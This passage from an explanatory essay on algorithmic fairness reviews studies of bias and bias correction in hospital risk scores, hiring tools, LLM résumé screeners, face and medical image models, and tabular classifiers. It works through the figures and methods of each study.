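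The model trained on avoidable costs predicted both avoidable costs and chronic conditions better than the total-cost model did, and it raised the Black share by half. It did worse only at predicting total spending, which was a doubtful measure of who would benefit from the programmes, because they work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on primary care and help at home. Changing the label therefore improves both accuracy and fairness if a hospital measures accuracy by avoidable costs, though it looks like a sacrifice of accuracy for fairness if the hospital uses total costs.

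The new labels have weaknesses too. A person has to see a doctor to receive a diagnosis, so a count of chronic conditions may also understate illness among people with poor access to care. All three models rest on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra help, which is not always true.

Enrolment was not based on the score alone, so doctors could have corrected the tool's choices, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent when the researchers instead picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, and the difference could easily be chance. Giving the same number of places to the patients whom the chronic-conditions model ranked highest would have raised the Black share to 29.2 percent. These top-ranked patients had 7.6 percent of all active chronic conditions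 in the population, compared with 3.3 percent for the patients who actually enrolled. However, the simulation ignored practical limits on enrolment, such as where patients received primary care.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients from across the country and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost, using the same features and training procedure. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This was only a trial, but in 2019 the researchers hoped to add the improvements to a later version of the tool.

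Other tools kept the same bias for some time. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer said that many of the algorithms used for this purpose had the same large bias. In KFF's June 2026 podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, he discussed how far the industry had come since his study.

### Learning from past hires

Employers have a similar problem. They would like to predict who will do a job well, but they don't know how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Past hiring decisions are a convenient substitute, but they reflect the preferences of whoever made them.

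Amazon trained a recruiting tool on past hiring data. Men had dominated some of the company's technical jobs, and the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women", as Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues recount in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025). Marking down these résumés helped the tool match the labels in its training data. Amazon has since discontinued it.

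A much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers tools that employers actually used to screen applicants. The Stanford-led project examined records of the vendor pymetrics from December 2018 to December 2022, which include 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, using only their gameplay. The training label was therefore current employment in the role, which does not measure job performance. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average,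 42 percent of applications scored below 0.5. Because a position received about 2,400 applications on average, the researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection.

The games do not show a name or a résumé, and pymetrics also tried to remove group differences from every model it built. In a study the company funded, outside researchers confirmed that it had done this for the seven models they inspected.

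### Results for each job

American regulators judge selection rates by the four-fifths rule, a looser version of statistical parity. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Across all of pymetrics's applications, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, so the vendor passes. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion.

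But the rule is meant for individual jobs, and pooling jobs can hide large differences between them. Suppose a warehouse and a bank each receive 100 Black and 100 white applicants. The warehouse's model recommends 80 Black and 60 white applicants, and the bank's model recommends 40 and 60. Together, the two models recommend 120 people from each group, a ratio of 1. Each model fails the rule separately, because the bank's recommends Black applicants at 0.67 times the rate of white applicants (40 / 60), and the warehouse's recommends white applicants at 0.75 times the rate of Black applicants (60 / 80).

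When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, they found adverse impact mainly against Black and Asian applicants.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
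| Further applications recommended if rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's summary for general readers, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26 percent as the share of Black applicants affected, but in the paper that figure refers to applications.

The percentages in the table are adjusted because some positions would fail by chance when hundreds are tested. Without that adjustment, 17.6 percent of positions fail for Black applicants and 8.5 percent for Asian applicants. The researchers could test only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and about 60 percent of all applicants had not. They therefore expect the true number of affected people to be higher.

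It is not clear why pymetrics's corrections failed for these jobs. A model that treats groups equally in one set of players may not do so among applicants for a particular job, but the researchers could not see how the company developed its models.

Rejections also tended to fall on the same people. Of those who applied for four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If the four decisions were independent and each rejected 42 percent of applicants, the figure would be about 3 percent. Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for every application within 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and there the rejections were consistent with independent decisions. Some of the difference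 may arise because real applicants vary in ability, while the economists designed their fictitious ones to be equally appealing.

### What the hiring data leave open

The hospital study could measure how a correction affected accuracy because its data included patients' later health. In the hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues did not know how well any applicant would have done the job or how accurately the models identified good workers, so they could not tell whether a model with smaller racial differences would have served the employers equally well. This matters legally because adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not by itself make a hiring practice illegal.

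They also did not know how managers used the recommendations, or whether people screening the same applicants would have treated the groups more equally. Stanford HAI's statement that the tools "increase racial bias" therefore goes further than the evidence. The results also come from one vendor with an unusual method and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

### Language models as résumé screeners

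Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to assess résumés without training it on their own past hires. This removes one source of bias, but the model has learned associations with race and sex from its earlier training. Iso and colleagues found that recent models showed less explicit bias by race and gender than earlier models, although bias related to applicants' education persisted.

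The improvement may depend on the test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and changed only the details that indicated race or sex. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models invited the different groups to interview at nearly equal rates. Karvonen and Marks then kept the warning but added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of the pattern at Amazon.

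In one test, changing the demographic details reversed the decision on 63 résumés, but none of the models' written explanations mentioned race or gender.

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran each model on texts associated with different groups, such as Black and white people, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction *u* along which the model represents race. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model assessed a résumé, they replaced every activation *v* with

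*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction *u*. If the group averages lie at 1 and 3, the correction moves every activation to 2 along that direction and leaves its other components unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, several models still favoured candidates from historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse. Although the researchers had derived the correction from other texts, it reduced this bias too. Across all tests on four open models, the gaps that remained after correction were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

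To see whether the correction damaged the models, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. These are small losses for three of the four models, but neither the number of general questions a corrected model answers nor the share of candidates it accepts shows whether it still picks the better candidate.

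*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) measures how accurately models match candidates to jobs. It finds that Match Score, a model built specifically for hiring, was more accurate and fairer than general language models, and it rejects the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But comparing different models cannot show how much accuracy a fairness correction takes away from any one of them. Match Score might have been even more accurate without its fairness adjustments.

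Accuracy in hiring is also hard to define without relying on past decisions. Researchers often compare a model's choices with human ratings or with the people whom employers hired, and both can be biased. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this by constructing pairs of résumés for which they knew the right answer. For each of 186 real job advertisements, they used language models to write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made a stronger version by adding some of the preferred qualifications and a weaker one by removing some of the required ones. A good screener should always choose the stronger résumé of a pair. They also made pairs with the same qualifications but different signs of race and gender, and a good screener should favor neither résumé in these pairs.

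The test covered nine models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 96 percent of pairs, but many of the others did not reach 95 percent, and accuracy fell when the two résumés were more alike. Models also often chose between equally qualified people even when they could decline to choose, and for some jobs, including software engineering, some models favoured Black and female candidates. The test is easier than real hiring, where one applicant seldom has all of another's qualifications plus more, so even a perfect score would not prove that a model screens well.

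Castleman and colleagues did not test any corrections, but their pairs could provide the measurement missing from Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Running the same model on the pairs before and after the change to its activations would show how many more or fewer of the stronger candidates it chose.

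## Face and medical image models

The main concern with image models has been that some groups of people rarely appear in the images. Hospital cost models and hiring tools learned from labels that measured the wrong thing, but developers of image models can often get better labels.

The standard example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph of the face. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). The researchers chose these countries to get a mix of skin colours and nearly equal numbers of women and men. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk.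 The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.

| Program | Overall accuracy | Errors, darker-skinned women | Errors, darker-skinned men | Errors, lighter-skinned women | Errors, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

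Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the test set but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors, depending on the program. Measuring errors by sex and skin type separately would have revealed only part of the problem. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7 percent of women and 12.9 percent of darker-skinned people, each roughly half its error rate for darker-skinned women.

### Unrepresentative photographs

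The benchmarks of the time, meaning the public test sets that developers used to compare programs, made such failures hard to see. One of them, IJB-A, came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had tried to make it geographically diverse. Buolamwini and Gebru found that only 4.4 percent of its 500 people were darker-skinned women, while 59.4 percent were lighter-skinned men. If each program had the same error rates by group on IJB-A's mix of people, IBM's overall accuracy would rise from 88 to 95 percent and Microsoft's from 94 to 98 percent, without any change to the programs. (Real scores would differ, because IJB-A's photographs are less uniform than official portraits.)

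The companies did not disclose their training images, so the researchers could not check directly whether those were unrepresentative too. They did test another explanation, that the African parliaments had published worse photographs. The South African portraits were consistently good and included many people of both skin types, yet Microsoft's system still made errors only on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training images, so skin colour itself may not be the cause.

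*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) examined widely used face datasets, trained new classifiers, and also identified unbalanced data as a principal cause of the gaps. This seems to conflict with Ceccon and colleagues, who found that removing most of a group from the training data often did little harm, but most of their datasets were tables. Education and working hours may predict income in much the same way for everyone, while a face classifier has to learn visual cues that differ more between groups.

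### The second test

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit.

| Program | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, 2017 | Same gap, 2018 | Fall in overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 5.7 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 8.3 points |
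| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 7.7 points |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Accuracy for lighter-skinned men barely improved because the programs already made very few mistakes on them. The companies therefore narrowed the gap while improving overall accuracy. Amazon's and Kairos's programs, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men.

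The companies' statements emphasised more diverse training data, but none of the companies published enough detail to separate its effect from that of other changes. They could also have tuned their programs to this kind of portrait, since the original paper described how to rebuild the test set. IBM's measured error rate depended heavily on the method of testing. The company reported 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent, because IBM counted only the photographs on which its program was at least 99 percent confident.

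Collecting more representative photographs can create problems that an accuracy score does not measure. To cover a wider range of faces, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to have them used for face recognition.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. A recognition program measures how similar two faces are and reports a match when the similarity score exceeds a threshold. It can compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph, or search a large database for a suspect.

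NIST regularly tests programs of the first kind. It sets each program's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match, then compares false match rates by age, sex and region of birth. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches arise mainly because some people's faces are alike, so they occur even with flawless photographs. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between groups remained in the latest results.

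The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an official British test, shows how trying to close a gap by moving the threshold affects police database searches. It evaluates the program that British police use to search about 19 million custody photographs, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. The database held another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

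| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct match found when the person was in the database** | | |
| All volunteers | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| Asian | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| White | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| **False match returned when the person was not in the database** | | |
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% |

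At the lower threshold, recall was nearly equal across the groups, but the false positive rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.1 percent for white women. For everyone in the test, the higher threshold eliminated false matches, which can bring an innocent person under suspicion. It also lowered recall by 7 points and opened an 11-point gap in recall between Asian and Black people, though a missed match mainly hurts the investigation.

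According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and raised the threshold for a possible match. They reversed the decision the next month because forces complained of too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Some of the lost matches were presumably false, so this figure does not show how many correct identifications the police lost.

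The government and the police refused to say which threshold is in use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts recall at over 99 percent at the police's setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, based on the laboratory's figures. It also says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every result by eye.

A better program can avoid the choice, at least on these photographs. The National Physical Laboratory ran the same test on a replacement from the company Idemia. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a wide range of thresholds at which the program found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches for any group. Gaps between groups appeared only outside that range. The older program was therefore well short of the Pareto frontier. According to Biometric Update's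 *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec replied that the police had an old version and that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias.

Despite its perfect score, the new program may still treat people unequally in use. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and generally well posed, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras. A test with 401 people can also miss small differences. NIST had found a similar link between accuracy and fairness in its 2019 study of database searches, where the most equitable programs were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

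### Testing corrections on equal terms

To isolate how much a fairness correction reduces accuracy, researchers have to apply different corrections to the same data and give each method an equal chance to perform well. Comparisons between different products, like the one that favoured Match Score in hiring, do not meet these conditions. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared corrections under these conditions on seven image datasets. Four contain pictures of people and two contain pictures of skin conditions. The last, Waterbirds, contains pictures of birds, grouped by whether the background is land or water.

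The researchers compared ordinary training, which minimises average error, with 13 alternatives. Five change the training images or how often each one appears, and eight change the training procedure or the model's outputs. They searched for the best settings for every method and dataset, using more than 10,000 hours on A100 chips.

The researchers chose as their baseline the ordinary model whose accuracy in the two groups was closest, overall, to the highest that any ordinary model reached in each group. Suppose those highest accuracies were 95 percent for group A and 90 percent for group B. A model with 95 and 84 percent is 6 points away, while one with 93 and 88 percent is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, away. The researchers would choose the second model, even though the first is more accurate for group A.

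They then sorted the corrected models by how accuracy for each group changed from the baseline. They preferred a model that improved accuracy for both groups, and if there were several, they chose the one with the smallest gap. If there were none, they accepted a model that improved accuracy for the worse-served group but reduced it for the other. As a last resort, they took a model that was worse for both groups. They never chose a model that helped only the group already ahead.

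### Levelling down

The researchers looked at each group separately because a gap can close without helping anyone. If a model is 90 percent accurate for one group and 80 percent for another, the gap disappears when accuracy for the second group rises to 90 percent, or when accuracy for the first falls to 80, which is called levelling down. In an extreme case, a model that guesses at random has no gap because it serves both groups equally badly.

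HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions, is a clear example from the benchmark. The model predicts whether a lesion is malignant, and the groups are younger and older patients. Only 14 percent of the lesions are malignant, so a model that labeled every lesion harmless would be 86 percent accurate. Tan and colleagues therefore used AUC, which measures how often a model ranks a malignant lesion above a harmless one and is given here in percent. The better-served group's AUC below is calculated by adding the gap to the other group's AUC.

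| Training method | AUC, worse-served group | AUC, better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 88.8 | 4.1 |
| GapReg | 82.6 | 85.6 | 3.1 |
| Bias Mimicking | 86.5 | 89.5 | 3.0 |

GapReg adds a penalty for differences between groups to the training loss, while Bias Mimicking changes which images the model is trained on. The two methods were equally successful at reducing the gap between age groups, but GapReg made the model worse at detecting cancer in both groups and Bias Mimicking made it better in both.

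Levelling down is especially hard to defend in medicine because missing one patient's cancer does not benefit any other patient. When an employer has a fixed number of jobs, by contrast, a job that one applicant loses goes to another, and loans involve the same trade-off. Tan and colleagues argue that giving up diagnostic accuracy for equality conflicts with doctors' duties to help patients and avoid harming them.

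### What the corrections cost

Most of the specialised methods did no better than well-tuned ordinary training. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise wavy hair, and 11 of the 13 alternatives came within one percentage point of ordinary training's accuracy. The best specialised method, FSCL, trains a model to represent images with the same label in similar ways, whichever group they come from. It improved results for both groups on four of the seven test sets, and no other specialised method did so on more than three.

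Some apparent improvements did not hold up on new data. Developers usually choose between models on a validation set, which is separate from the training set and the final test set. A method called DFR improved results for both groups on all seven validation sets, but on only two of the test sets.

Tuning also greatly affected the comparison. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model in response to its errors, changed both accuracy and the results for each group, and the best choice varied by dataset. Starting from a model already trained on other images also often helped. A researcher who tunes a new correction carefully but leaves ordinary training on default settings can therefore make the correction look better than it is.

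The most successful alternative was RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness. It applies random changes to the training images, such as rotating them or altering their contrast, while keeping the labels the same. These changes add no new people to the data, but they make it harder for a model to rely on details such as the lighting. The table shows AUC for the two skin datasets and accuracy for the others, averaged over five runs.

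| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Result, ordinary training | Result, RandAugment | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair | Women, men | 86.6 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| UTKFace: sex | White, other | 92.8 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| FairFace: ethnicity | Women, men | 66.8 | 68.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Facet: whether the face is visible | Women, men | 67.6 | 67.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
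| HAM10000: malignant lesion | Younger, older | 88.4 | 89.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Fitz17k: malignant skin condition | Lighter, darker skin | 89.7 | 91.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Land, water background | 85.6 | 86.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

RandAugment improved the overall result on every dataset. The gap between groups narrowed clearly on only two, Facet and Fitz17k, although Tan and colleagues say that the method consistently makes groups more equal. On FairFace, accuracy for the worse-served group rose from 66.3 to 67.7 percent, but the gap grew because the other group gained more. A change in the gap therefore does not show whether accuracy rose or fell.

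The clearest trade-offs came from regularisation, the approach that GapReg uses. In its simplest form, training minimises

average error + λ × gap

where a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. On CelebA, GapReg raised the model's score for equalized odds from 82 to 94, on a scale where higher means more equal, and lowered accuracy by one point. MCDP, a similar method, raised the score for statistical parity from 67 to 93, and accuracy fell by six points. This second sacrifice seems pointless, since there is no reason for a model to find wavy hair equally often in women and men if it is more common in one group. Across the seven test sets, GapReg made results worse for both groups on five and better for both on none. But regularisation does not always reduce accuracy: on Fitz17k, MCDP had the highest AUC of any method.

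Several corrections had much better results on Waterbirds than on pictures of people. DFR, for example, raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 86 to 90 percent and halved the gap. Tan and colleagues suspect that a misleading background is easier to correct for than differences between social groups, and warn against judging fairness methods on datasets like Waterbirds.

They also tested general models from 2024 and 2025 that answer questions about images. Gemma 3 27B guessed sex on UTKFace with 97 percent accuracy and a gap of 0.9 points, better on both measures than the specially trained models. On CelebA, its gap of 4.5 points was also smaller than theirs, but its accuracy was only 74 percent. Larger models were not reliably fairer. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had higher average accuracy than the 11-billion-parameter version (76.0 versus 74.5 percent) but also a larger average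 gap (11.1 versus 10.1 points).

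## Seventeen corrections tested on five standard datasets

Most research on fairness corrections uses tables of records rather than pictures. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications about correcting models trained on such tables. Of these, 123 correct the training data, 212 change the training procedure and 56 adjust the outputs, and some do more than one. Researchers usually test their methods on the same few public datasets, so many corrections can be run side by side.

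### Reweighing the Adult data

Adult, a set of 1994 census records, is one of the most popular of these datasets. Most fairness studies use a version with 45,222 people. In that version, 31 percent of the men have the label "high income" (more than $50,000 a year), compared with 11 percent of the women and 24.8 percent overall. A model trained on these records will predict high income more often for men.

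Reweighing, which according to Hort and colleagues dates from 2009, changes how much each record counts in training, so that sex and income are unrelated in the weighted data. Each record gets the weight

weight = P(label) / P(label | group)

The numerator is the share of all people who have the label, and the denominator is the share within the person's own group.

| Records | Share of their own sex | Share of everyone with that label | Weight |
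|---|---|---|---|
| High-income women | 11% | 24.8% | 2.25 |
| Low-income women | 89% | 75.2% | 0.84 |
| High-income men | 31% | 24.8% | 0.80 |
| Low-income men | 69% | 75.2% | 1.09 |

Among 100 women, the 11 high earners now count as 11 × 2.25, or about 24.8 people, and the 89 low earners count as about 75.2. The total is still 100, so women as a group have the same influence on training as before. The same calculation for 100 men also gives about 24.8 high earners and 75.2 low earners.

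Training programs add up the penalties for a model's errors, and each record's weight multiplies its penalty. Misclassifying a high-income woman therefore carries 2.8 times the penalty of misclassifying a high-income man (2.25 / 0.80), and the model becomes more likely to predict high income for people who resemble high-earning women. If a program does not support weights, developers can instead draw a new training set at random, giving records with larger weights a higher chance of selection. Neither method changes the features or labels.

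The formula would give the same weights whether women's recorded incomes were all accurate or half of them were wrong. The test set also keeps its original labels, so a model that predicts high income equally often for both sexes must make errors. Just over two-thirds of the people in Adult are men. Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's income, equalising the rates with the fewest errors would mean predicting high income for 31 percent of women instead of 11 percent, which would make about 6 percent of all predictions wrong. Reweighing only moves a model towards equal rates, so it usually reduces accuracy by less than that.

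### Changing the training procedure or the outputs

Adversarial debiasing is an in-processing method that trains two models together. One predicts income. The other, called the adversary, tries to guess each person's sex from the first model's prediction, and it can do better than chance if women tend to get lower scores. Training adjusts the income model to minimise

prediction error − α × adversary's error

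while the adversary keeps adjusting to guess as well as it can. A larger α puts more weight on hiding a person's sex. If the adversary sees only the score, it can do no better than chance once the scores have the same distribution for men and women, and selection rates are then equal at any cut-off. A developer who wants equalized odds also shows the adversary the true label, so that the scores have to match among high earners and among low earners separately.

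Reject option classification is a post-processing method that changes only a model's least certain predictions. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the developer treats scores between 0.4 and 0.6 as uncertain. Within that band, every woman gets the favourable prediction and every man gets the unfavourable one, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men. The developer widens or narrows the band until the gap between groups is small enough. These changes reduce accuracy only slightly because they affect just the people near the cut-off.

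### The 17-method comparison

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared these three methods with nine others. They count 17 methods in all, because some come in several versions that aim at different fairness measures. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Protected attributes | Most common label |
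|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race | No (75.2%) |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | Reoffending within two years | Sex, race | No (54.5%) |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good credit | Sex, age | Yes (70.0%) |
| Bank Marketing | 30,488 | Customer opens a deposit account | Age | No (87.3%) |
| Medical Survey 2015 | 15,830 | High use of health care | Race | No (82.8%) |

The researchers paired datasets with protected attributes to make eight tasks, and trained seven types of model on each, from logistic regression (a simple linear method) to neural networks. They ran every combination of correction, task and model type 50 times, with a new random split of the data each time, and compared the results with those of uncorrected models.

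On average, a measure of predictive performance fell significantly in 53 percent of the combinations, and accuracy fell in 66 percent. Fairness measures improved significantly in only 46 percent. The gap in selection rates narrowed in 59 percent of the combinations and the gap in recall in 52 percent, but the gap in overall error rates narrowed in 24 percent.

"Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation for a change, whatever its size. Chen and colleagues measure the size of a change by dividing it by the normal variation between runs, and call the result large if it is at least 0.8. By this standard, performance fell by a large amount in 42 percent of cases. But if accuracy normally varies by 0.3 percentage points between runs, a fall of 0.25 points counts as large. Chen and colleagues do not convert the losses into percentage points for each method, so their study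 shows which methods lose more accuracy than others but not whether the losses would matter to a developer.

The methods differed widely. Reweighing significantly lowered performance in 27 percent of cases, fewer than any other method, and the drop was large in 10 percent. Learning Fair Representations did worst, with large drops in 89 percent of cases. It replaces the original features with new ones that carry less information about the protected attribute. The table gives the average rank of six of the 17 methods, where lower is better.

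| Method | What it changes | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairway | Training data and procedure | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Training data | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Reweighing | Training data | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training procedure | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Reject option, aimed at statistical parity | Outputs | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Learning Fair Representations | Training data | 14 | 2 | 15 |

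Among these six, the methods that kept the most accuracy generally did less to equalise selection rates. Reweighing did fairly well on both. Chen and colleagues suggest that it preserves performance because it changes no features or labels and so adds no noise to the data.

Many of the failures arose because the researchers also judged methods by fairness measures that those methods were not designed to improve. The version of reject option classification designed for statistical parity worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in only 1.3 percent of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the average of the gaps in recall and false positive rates in 22.6 percent. A developer who uses a method built for their chosen fairness criterion can therefore expect better results than the overall figures suggest.

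### A baseline that any correction should beat

A gap between groups can shrink simply because a model has become worse. To check for this, the researchers used a procedure called Fairea, which picks a random share *q* of an ordinary model's predictions and replaces them with the most common label in the data. In Adult that label is "low income". If *q* is one half, the model predicts high income for half as many men and half as many women as before, so the gap in selection rates halves as well. In general,

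new gap = (1 − *q*) × old gap

new accuracy = (1 − *q*) × old accuracy + *q* × share of the most common label

Suppose an income model is 85 percent accurate and has an 18-point gap. Replacing every prediction removes the gap and leaves 75.2 percent accuracy, but makes the model useless. Replacing a random half of the predictions gives a 9-point gap and an accuracy of (85 + 75.2) / 2, or 80.1 percent. Random replacement uses no information about anyone, so a real correction that narrows the gap to 9 points should be more than 80.1 percent accurate. If it is only 79 percent accurate, the developer would do better to replace a random half of the predictions.

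Across all methods, 25 percent of runs worsened both performance and fairness. Reweighing did best. It improved both in 27 percent of its runs, lost some performance but beat the baseline in another 50 percent, and worsened both in 12 percent. The weakest method, a form of post-processing, worsened both in 68 percent.

No method was best everywhere. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then searches for a model that is both accurate and fair, had the best trade-off more often than any other method, but only in 30 percent of comparisons. Optimized Pre-processing came first in 77 percent of the comparisons for sex in the COMPAS data but in none of those for Adult or German Credit.

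Results were worst on Bank Marketing, where 87.3 percent of customers have the same label. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the label imbalance, which makes prediction harder. I think the baseline is probably also part of the reason. If a model is 90 percent accurate on these data, replacing a random half of its predictions with the majority label lowers accuracy by only 1.35 points, so a correction has to lose very little accuracy to do better.

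The baseline also fails for one of the four fairness measures, the difference in error rates between groups. If a model predicts low income for everyone in Adult, it is wrong about 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Making the model worse does not close that gap, so the researchers had to leave the measure out of this part of the study.

### Who gains and who loses

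An overall trade-off does not show whose predictions changed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, examined this for eight methods on the same five datasets. They trained four types of model on each of the eight tasks, which gave 32 cases per method, and repeated each case 20 times. These are the averages across all 32 cases, where selection means receiving the favourable prediction:

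| | Selection rate, advantaged group | Selection rate, disadvantaged group | Recall, advantaged group | Recall, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 46.2% | 39.7% | 66.9% | 68.7% |

Fair-SMOTE adds artificial records until every combination of group and label is equally common, and removes ambiguous records. Like the other methods, it raised the rates of the disadvantaged group and lowered those of the advantaged group. Across all eight methods, the selection rate of the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 64 percent of cases, and that of the advantaged group fell in 52 percent. This differs from the levelling down that researchers have found in image models. According to the team, the results differ because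 image models often fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness constraint and then do badly on new images, while corrections on tabular data had much the same effect on training and test data.

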